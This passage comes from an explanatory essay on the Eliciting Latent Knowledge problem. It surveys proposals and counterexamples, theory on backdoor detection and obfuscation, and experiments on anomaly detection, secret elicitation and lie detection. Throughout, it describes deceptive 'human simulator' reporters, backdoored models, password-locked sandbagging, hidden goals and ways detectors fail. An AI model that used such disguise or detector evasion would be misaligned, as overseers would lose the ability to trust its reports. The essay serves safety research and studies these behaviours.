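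The same reply seems to work against a penalty on computation time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 10⁹ operations to answer a question, however large the predictor is, and that a direct translator takes 10 operations for each node in the predictor's Bayes net.

| Nodes in the predictor's net | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter the penalty favours |
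|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁷ operations | 10⁹ operations | Direct translator |
| 10⁸ | 10⁹ operations | 10⁹ operations | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ operations | 10⁹ operations | Human simulator |

Above 10⁸ nodes, the simulator needs less compute than the translator. At 10¹³ nodes, a size that Christiano and colleagues mention, the translator needs 100,000 times as much compute as the simulator.

Although this counterexample is about computation, it doesn't rely on competitiveness. The penalty compares one reporter with another, whereas competitiveness compares the whole system with the unaligned benchmark. If the predictor used 10,000 operations on each node, a translator that used another 10 would add only 0.1% to the running time. Developers could easily accept that increase, but training would still not select the honest reporter.

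The weak point in the example is the fixed number of operations, 10⁹. The simulator that defeated the human operator had to reason as well as it could with human concepts, which may take more computation as situations become harder. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. If this advantage grows with the predictor, the translator may need less computation than the simulator however large the predictor becomes.

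The breaker therefore has to argue that the training cases never make human inference hard enough. Some inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are extremely hard, but both reporters may fail at them equally. The builder would need questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning but easy for a reporter that can look up what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset of such questions. They wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" to the builder than any earlier one, and left the idea for further research.

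### Penalties on late information, generality and inconsistency

The predictor forecasts the footage at the end of its computation, after it has worked out what is happening in the room. A human simulator needs the footage, while a direct translator can read the earlier steps. The builder can therefore favour the translator by penalising a reporter for both its own computation and the computation that produced what it reads. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves behind a fake screen that tears an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen will tear.

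The breaker's example reverses the order of events. A skilled robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that humans will believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may not steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that humans will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may produce a reporter that uses it. Again, the failure comes from a possible sequence of events and would remain under any budget.

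Another penalty relies on the fact that a translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes in the predictor's net are equal, which would produce nonsense with a different predictor. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter more heavily if it gives plausible answers with many predictors.

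A bad reporter can escape this penalty by memorising its own predictor, quickly checking before each answer that the predictor hasn't changed, and giving nonsense answers if it has. The reporter then works with only that predictor. Memorising a complicated predictor would take many parameters, so a penalty on complexity would rule out such a reporter. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe, such as a model of a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

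Christiano and colleagues saw a difficulty with this combination. A good predictor must also describe the starting state of the world, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that description can't be simple. They doubted this would rescue the proposal, because both reporters are equally good at capturing the part of the predictor that describes humans. But they said the question was not completely settled.

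They also thought the penalty had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they called the apparently typical case. They rejected it because of a predictor they had no reason to think likely, which makes this the clearest instance of the worst-case requirement deciding the outcome.

The last penalty is for answers that look reasonable individually but are inconsistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. For action sequences that repeatedly read one memory location, the predictor gives a 49% chance that the vault tampers with the camera and a 1% chance that it really stops the robber. Humans don't see why the memory matters and give each outcome a 1% chance.

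The predictor's forecasts show the diamond looking safe in about half of these cases. A human simulator has to explain those cases using human beliefs, under which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so it reports each in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two were independent. Human reviewers could treat the unusually rare overlap in the simulator's reports as a sign of dishonesty.

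A bad reporter can learn what the reviewers check and adjust its answers to pass. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where human beliefs are mistaken. Getting that seems to require running the predictor many times, which would remove the reporter's speed advantage. The breaker suggests that the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human net has size N, this model might have size 2N and the predictor's net 10¹² × N. If compute is proportional to size, running the intermediate model a thousand times takes 2,000N units of compute, a tiny fraction of what one pass through the predictor takes.

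Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight". They suspected that a way to cheat always exists, because many false stories are consistent, but were much less sure that a reporter could always find one quickly. They thought it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

### Ideas without a counterexample

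In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues described three approaches that had no clear counterexample, mainly because the approaches were not yet precise enough. One combines the penalties with imitative generalization. The penalties might force even a bad reporter to work out the direct translation and use it alongside misleading shortcuts. If humans could learn both, they could keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. The researchers put the chance of improving the penalties enough to force this at below 50%.

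Another approach gives the reporter only a few facts about each concept, for instance that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and searches for a definition in the predictor's terms that fits them. This could make the direct translator much shorter. But the search would need to exclude the human simulator, and the researchers didn't know whether there was a suitable way to do that.

The approach that most excited the researchers looks at why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect structure already in the predictor, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. A training method that could tell the two apart could favour the translator, but the researchers admitted they had no good definition of a reason.

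The 2021 report therefore doesn't show that the combined standard is impossible to meet. At the time, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that ELK contained any fundamental difficulty rather than many technical problems with particular methods. They expressed doubts about three of the nine counterexamples in the table, which concern the penalties for computation time, for working with many predictors and for inconsistency.

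| Proposal | Counterexample | Requirement relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | A human simulator gives the same answers in training | Worst-case robustness |
| Labels from a human operator | A reporter reasons better than any human, but only with human concepts | Worst-case robustness |
| AI-assisted science | Gradient descent acquires the same knowledge for less computation | Competitiveness, openly, in a world that is only plausible |
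| Imitative generalization | Ontology mismatch: the best Bayes net has no place for familiar concepts | Worst-case robustness, after competitiveness has ruled out science |
| Penalise complexity | Translation from a very large predictor is more complex than simulating a human | Worst-case robustness |
| Penalise computation time | Human inference stays easy on the training cases | Worst-case robustness |
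| Penalise use of downstream variables | What humans will believe becomes clear before what is true | Worst-case robustness |
| Penalise working with many predictors | A reporter memorises a predictor that is huge but simple to describe | Worst-case robustness |
| Penalise inconsistency | A reporter learns to pass the consistency checks cheaply | Worst-case robustness |

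## Unsolved or unsolvable

Every known proposal for solving ELK has failed, which is compatible with three claims: nobody has found a solution, researchers stopped looking for one, and no solution exists. ARC's requirement that a solution be competitive and work in the worst case made ELK unsolvable only if the third claim is true, and that claim has the least evidence.

### The odds and the prize

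In 2021 Christiano and colleagues disagreed about the chance of success. Christiano's own estimates were 50% for a worst-case solution and 25% for major progress within a year. The group hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be significantly closer either to a solution or to a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They thought that if there was a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured it.

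Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress in 2022. If 2022 brought no major progress, the chance of a solution should still have been at least one in three. It would be that low only if major progress was possible solely in worlds where a solution exists. Ruling out major progress would then remove 25 of the 50 percentage points he gave to those worlds, leaving 25 out of the remaining 75.

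Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder and propose solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Most of the proposals came late, as ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covers entries from before 14 January, counts only 30 from 25 people, with $70,000 going to eight of them.

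A prize meant that a proposal got past every counterexample ARC had listed so far, not that it solved ELK. ARC then described a new counterexample to each winning proposal. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered. This suggests that the obvious ideas were running out, but only weakly, because the entrants had presumably started from the same report.

The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal activations. Honest answers should help, since they summarise the predictor's state in a simple form. But a bad reporter can hide the same information in its choice of words. Even if developers strip out the wording and check the answers for consistency, the reporter can still hide information in its answers about things the footage leaves open, such as what is happening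 on the dark side of the Moon. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because it thought this counterexample needed a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", but they still failed the worst-case requirement.

Other winners proposed training a reporter for each of a series of predictors, with each predictor slightly more powerful than the last. Direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about a weak predictor, and with small updates, later reporters might keep translating directly. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world. For example, a model of the Game of Life that tracked individual cells might begin to track moving objects as well. The direct translator then needs a whole new set of definitions at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler.

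Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The tenth attempt barely differs from the ninth, but the human simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty requires some measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's internal states. But if those states describe the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly, even though it may correspond to a large change in the world.

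Competitiveness was also an obstacle for entrants who wanted to train predictors in simulations, where developers know the true answers. ARC worried that nobody could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and that predictors trained in them would therefore perform worse than those trained on the real world.

The other main families met these counterexamples:

| Proposal | ARC's counterexample |
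|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter that reads many of the predictor's activations | It may take fewer activations to work out what a human will believe than to work out what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage from it | The best compression may itself rely on simulating a human, if there is a cheap way to do that |
| Change the predictor's state so that one answer changes, then check the other answers | A reporter can detect the change and simulate a human reasoning about the altered case |
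| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons as a human would | The predictor can describe an imaginary computer that is running the calculation it needs |
| Train many reporters and require them to agree | Agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators |

### Whether the search stopped

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano wrote that over the past year ARC had moved almost entirely to one approach, the 2021 idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. ARC now hoped to explain why a model makes its usual predictions and then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. Christiano described this as a continuation of work on ELK and was optimistic about it overall.

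The approach needs a way to find explanations, and Christiano thought there was "a good chance that it won't be possible (via this plan or any other)". ARC's ideas for finding explanations failed on some examples, which also looked to him like cases where no approach to ELK would work. In these cases, gradient descent cannot learn the direct translator even if someone supplies the right labels. Neither better data nor a penalty on bad reporters would help, because both only change which reporter training selects from those it can find. This is the closest ARC came to describing an unsolvable case. A builder could still look for another way to construct the translator, or argue that the model does not know the answer in ARC's sense.

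In a summary of a follow-up post, the Alignment Research Center called finding explanations a relatively unambitious goal. If it proved intractable, that would be an important obstacle not only to eliciting latent knowledge but also to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

Some of this work continues. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full-time, and lists the agenda's target as the worst case. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that the organisation's theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022. But most of that effort goes into tools that a solution might need. Since the contest, few people seem to have searched directly for a training method that meets the combined standard, so the lack of one in 2026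 adds little to the evidence from 2022.

### A game about backdoors

Nobody can yet prove that ARC's version of ELK has no solution without a formal definition of knowledge, but theorists have proved results about simpler problems that resemble it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. They intended a backdoored model as an analogy for one that cooperates whenever it detects signs of being in training and misbehaves otherwise. In the vault example, the original model might correspond to the direct translator, the altered one to a human simulator that gives the same answers almost everywhere, and the trigger to a perfect photograph.

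They set up a game over a class of functions, each of which takes n bits and returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from the class and a distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
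4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs, and has to say which pair it is.

Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable with a given level of confidence if a single method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could put an oddity in f at that point and produce f* by moving the oddity elsewhere, and the defender could not tell the altered function from the original. The defender also has to be given a suspicious input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors which no efficient defender can detect by examining the model alone.

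### What a defender can detect

With unlimited computation, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, up to that constant. If the attacker can change one answer in a hundred, the defender may do no better than guess.

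The defender can win by learning a new function from a sample of inputs and the suspect function's answers, then comparing the two functions on the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it will probably miss every input on which f and f* differ, so nothing in it would lead the new function to reproduce the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The general version takes exponential time, so the researchers also asked what a defender could do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

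| Class of functions | Can a polynomial-time defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that a program can learn in polynomial time | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Open when the paper came out |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, under two standard cryptographic assumptions |

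These results assume that ε is small enough, because a class with too large an ε would be hard to defend even with unlimited computation.

Decision trees have a defence that does not involve learning. At each step, a tree checks one bit of the input and goes left or right, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If no path checks the same bit twice, a leaf d steps down receives 1/2^d of random inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more steps down.

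Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered one. These two paths check at most a + b different bits. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits gets different answers from the two trees, so they disagree on at least 1/2^(a+b) of inputs. If the attacker may change at most one answer in 2^60, then a + b must be at least 60. The trigger was random, so a is almost certainly below 30, in which case b must be above 30. To detect the trigger, the defender only has to check whether an input reaches an unusually deep leaf in the altered tree.

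In this case, examining how the answer was produced is faster than relearning the function. But such a simple check can fail even without cryptography. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on a single input, although every part of the altered formula receives only common patterns of inputs. A defender checking for unusual patterns would see nothing wrong until someone rewrote the formula.

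### Programs that hide how they work

The negative result for circuits assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites other programs without changing their outputs. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no polynomial-time observer can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscators are possible, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient one whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

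The attacker in the proof starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to compute a bit for each input. The bits look random to anyone without the key. The attacker obfuscates this circuit and uses it as f. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which works on every other input but gives no clue about the bit at the trigger. The attacker then builds a second circuit that uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it, and obfuscates it to get f*.

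A third circuit, which uses the punctured key but has the right answer written in, shows why the defender fails. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Changing the right answer to the wrong one produces f*, and this change is also undetectable because someone with only the punctured key cannot tell which bit is correct. The defender therefore cannot distinguish f from f*, which disagree on only one of 2^n inputs, and does barely better than guessing.

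A trained neural network is a program, and someone could obfuscate its weights in the same way. A method that inspects only finished weights and has to work for every possible network would then fail. In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center called standard analysis "hopeless in the worst case" if this can happen. It described obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except its behaviour. That is stronger than the formal definition, but the backdoor proof needs only the formal version.

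Some entrants in the ELK contest had already run into this obstacle when they proposed identifying a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that training might produce an obfuscated simulator, which nobody could easily adapt to predict humans. It thought disguises much simpler than indistinguishability obfuscation would defeat these proposals.

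The failure for circuits comes entirely from the limit on computation. If every function in a class can be described in R bits, the class contains at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. For circuits of polynomial size, R grows polynomially with n, while the attacker in the proof changes only one answer in 2^n. A defender with unlimited computation would therefore win almost every time. But a developer couldn't fix the problem by relaxing ARC's competitiveness requirement to allow three or thirty times the benchmark's compute, since the theorem rules out every polynomial-time defender.

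### Whether an explanation exists

Obfuscation can make an explanation of a program hard to find even if a short one exists. Whether a short explanation always exists is a separate question, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned into a conjecture. In ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman began with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

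Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all possible strings, each would have about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. Treating these chances as independent, the probability that none of them does is about

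(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 1,024. The probability of no matches is about 10^(−445).

Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, so it never produces a match. Its structure makes the reason obvious. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

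- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice would explain the coincidence by identifying the structure that makes it unsurprising. Neyman noted that the formal statement doesn't guarantee this, because a checker might meet both conditions with advice that has no natural interpretation.

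Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short, easily checked proof of unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists expect that to be false. ARC's weaker condition allows the checker to accept some circuits without the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the rest. The same rough count then gives it about a 1 in e, or 37%, chance of having P. The checker has to accept every such circuit that has P, so pointing out the unchanged bits ought to be enough for it to accept. It will then also accept some circuits that lack P, so an accepted explanation shows that P is plausible but doesn't prove it.

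Neyman wrote that if the conjecture were refuted, ARC might lose faith that neural networks have explanations and change direction. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have P purely by chance. A clear mathematical result is therefore more likely to refute the conjecture than to prove it.

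Other researchers have taken up the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. *Heuristic explanations* lists a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture. As of November 2026, none of the recent posts on the Alignment Research Center's website announced that anyone had settled the conjecture. In its 2026 overview, the center conceded that it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate.

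### Watching training

Obfuscation and the no-coincidence conjecture are compatible. An obfuscated circuit may have a short explanation, such as the original program and the steps used to disguise it, even though no polynomial-time algorithm can recover that explanation from the circuit alone. In the backdoor proof, anyone with the original key could compute the right answer for the trigger and see that f* gives the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues concluded that access to the whole training process, including the data, might let a defender find a trigger despite obfuscation.

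By 2026 the Alignment Research Center's plan included recording structure as training adds it to the weights, then giving that record as advice to a method for estimating the model's behaviour. Researchers would then have to show that they could keep an explanation up to date during training, rather than recover one from any set of finished weights. Training starts from random weights, which have little structure to explain. If researchers can revise the explanation after each step so that it still covers the model, they will end with an explanation of the finished model.

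If revising the explanation adds 10% to the compute for each training step, it adds about 10% to the compute for the whole run. A search that starts from the finished weights has no such limit on the compute it might need.

Nobody has shown that the revisions are possible within that limit. A new ability might emerge over thousands of tiny changes, none of which has a recognisable meaning. A complete record of training can also take too much computation to use. The overview gives the example of AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so a short program accounts for everything in it, but running that program means repeating the training. ARC suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, and describes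 this part of its agenda as half-baked.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to have changed its mind about whether understanding a model requires information about its training. In 2022 it wrote that a model's weights "screen off the training process", so an explanation of the model's behaviour should not need to refer to training. In its 2026 overview, ARC says that watching training is necessary for methods that have to withstand adversarial pressure. Both claims can be true if the weights contain everything an explanation needs but nobody can extract it quickly enough.

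### Designed weights and trained weights

The result about obfuscated circuits rules out an efficient method that examines only finished weights and works even if someone has designed them to be unreadable. It doesn't make ELK unsolvable, because the 2021 problem statement allows a builder to change how the model is trained, and therefore to watch training.

Gradient descent is not optimizing weights to hide how a model works. In the backdoor paper, Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but they found it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in some looser sense. The worst case covers only models that training could plausibly produce, so a breaker who uses obfuscation against a proposal needs a coherent account of how gradient descent would produce it.

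A builder can make that story more plausible. Ordinary training doesn't reward hiding a computation, because hiding it doesn't reduce error. But if developers also penalise anything that looks like a human simulator, a disguised simulator scores better than an obvious one, so training selects for disguise. The contest entries that tried to recognise human simulators failed for this reason, and ARC's 2026 plan creates the same selection pressure because it trains the model to lower the estimated risk.

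The positive results don't carry over easily either. The attacker in the game needs a method that works for a random trigger, but a deceptive model has no such limit. It might misbehave only on inputs that its training made special. Relearning the function is also a doubtful defence if learning produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for defences that look at how a model reaches an answer, like the check on the depth of a leaf, but they had few examples of such defences.

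Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training strategies that choose between agents by their behaviour, so it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Neither theorem covers a method that records how a network's structure develops. Proving that no such method can work would require a formal definition of knowledge and a formal account of which networks gradient descent could plausibly produce.

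## What becomes possible when one requirement is dropped

If requiring solutions to be both competitive and worst-case caused the stalemate, dropping one requirement should make ELK noticeably easier. Most experiments since 2022 have in effect dropped worst-case robustness. Researchers take an existing model, plant a secret in it or find something it already withholds, and measure how much of this a method can recover. The methods usually need few resources, so competitiveness is rarely the obstacle. Work on resource-intensive methods is rarer and mostly theoretical.

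A high score in such an experiment is good evidence about ELK only if a direct translator and a human simulator would have scored differently. The evidence is also weaker if humans could have checked the hidden fact, because developers need ELK most for facts that humans can't check.

### Early probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. A human simulator's beliefs can be just as consistent, so the search might find those instead. Mallen and colleagues then made the first "quirky" models, which gave systematically wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. According to a brief summary of this work in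 *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes on the middle layers often found the right answer regardless of the model's output. Later results have been more mixed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined a probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, it caught 73.2%.

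### Quirky models and anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used quirky models to test mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, on twelve sets of simple questions, eight of them about arithmetic or cities. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from a "Bob-like" group.

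The original quirky models used only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name, so they used 16 names in each group. On all but one task, detection was no better with the extra names, and it was often much worse.

The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, asked under four Alice-like names. They then had to identify the Bob cases among the hardest quarter, which were asked under new names. The vault owners are in a similar situation, because they can vouch for simple cases but need help with hard ones.

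Each detector combined some features of the model's computation with a rule for scoring how unusual they were. The features included:

- activations from different layers
- estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer
- how far changes inside the network could mislead a probe that predicted the answer
- the output of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features
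- the output of a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements
- how much the answer moved when someone rephrased the question.

The Mahalanobis distance, one scoring rule, measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case, allowing for how the features normally vary together. The local outlier factor, another rule, compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. "Online" detectors used only trusted cases before the test, while "offline" detectors could also use the test cases, without labels.

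The scores below are AUROCs, rounded to two decimal places. An AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
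| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

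Some of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. On the hemisphere, implication and science questions, Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment questions, but detection was still poor. The population and science questions were also flawed because nearly all the easy answers were "true" and nearly all the hard ones were "false".

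Averaged over tasks, the best offline detector scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best online detectors scored about 0.85 and 0.76. The misconception probe reached only 0.64 on Mistral, and rephrasing the question did no better than chance. Detectors that used activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, whatever their scoring rule, so running several of them adds little protection.

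One result is encouraging for MAD. When Bob's rule gives the right answer, the output doesn't show that the model used it. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector that used activations scored 0.828 on these cases, slightly better than its 0.790 on cases where Alice's and Bob's answers differed.

Johnston and colleagues thought mechanistic anomaly detection might be useful when little is at stake, because a developer could collect failures as they occurred and use them to improve the detector. When the stakes are high, the detector would have to catch the first failure. No detector they tested worked on every model and task, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict where one would fail. They warned that performance on a real task could fall to chance.

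The detectors could distinguish a model following Alice's method from one following Bob's, but a direct translator and a human simulator differ in another way. A human simulator uses the same method throughout, working out what a human would believe in the trusted cases as well as in the hard ones, so a detector trained on the trusted cases would not flag how it answered the hard ones as unusual. The researchers also knew the right answer to every question.

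### Secrets that a model keeps

Other experiments try to recover the withheld fact itself. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed instructions encoded in Base64, and one adapted its replies to a user of a particular gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

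The best methods gave the model the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. The auditor using these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The methods did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

Methods that used the models' internals also helped, but less. When someone asks directly for the secret, the model can refuse without using it, so its activations may not contain the secret. The vault's predictor, by contrast, has to use what it knows about the tampering to make its forecasts. An earlier draft of the study overrated these methods because the small training sets had left traces in the activations that made the secrets too easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding at least ten times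 as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than those it acquires in other ways. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese language models that withhold or falsify facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. They took the facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another.

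Across ten attempts at each question, one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%, and it couldn't have learned the facts from those examples. Simpler methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. One put 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, and another had the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

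Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made the models more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with random questions and answers. Casademunt and colleagues concluded that some methods succeed by impairing a model's ability to hide information rather than by encouraging honesty. These methods may work only because the models had learned to state the facts before developers trained them not to. A reporter that had been a human simulator from the start might never have learned to state them, so the methods might not work on it.

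### Honesty training without the answers

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, came closer to ARC's problem by not allowing their methods any labels from the tasks they tested. A method could learn from honest answers to other questions, and the researchers then measured whether the honesty carried over. They used five settings, all with versions of Anthropic's Claude:

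- a model playing a role that puts pressure on it to lie
- a model that gives wrong answers to users who seem to intend harm
- a model that does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password
- a model that follows instructions in a cipher and denies doing so
- a model with a hidden goal.

The models initially answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning them on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code or general web text had much less effect. The hidden goal was the hardest to reveal. Honesty about it reached 36% with fine-tuning and 10% with prompting.

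The cipher setting partly separates the two reporters. An overseer who can't read the cipher doesn't know what the instruction says, so a model that simulated this overseer couldn't report it. With the best combination of training and prompting, the model was honest at least about 80% of the time, and in one example it correctly reported an instruction to treat each moment "like high drama". But simulating an overseer who could read the cipher would produce the same answer. The cipher shifts each letter 19 places along the alphabet, so any human with the key could check the answer.

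Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies by quoting a model's statements back to it and asking whether they were false. The average AUROC was 0.82, rising to 0.88 with honesty training and a suitable prompt. Truth probes did worse in early tests, and the researchers didn't pursue them. Even models trained to lie often recognised their lies when shown them in another context. This suggests that training a model to lie on one subject doesn't automatically make it lie consistently, which is encouraging for a developer who has given up worst-case robustness. But the researchers hadn't tried hard to create consistent liars.

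### New kinds of lie

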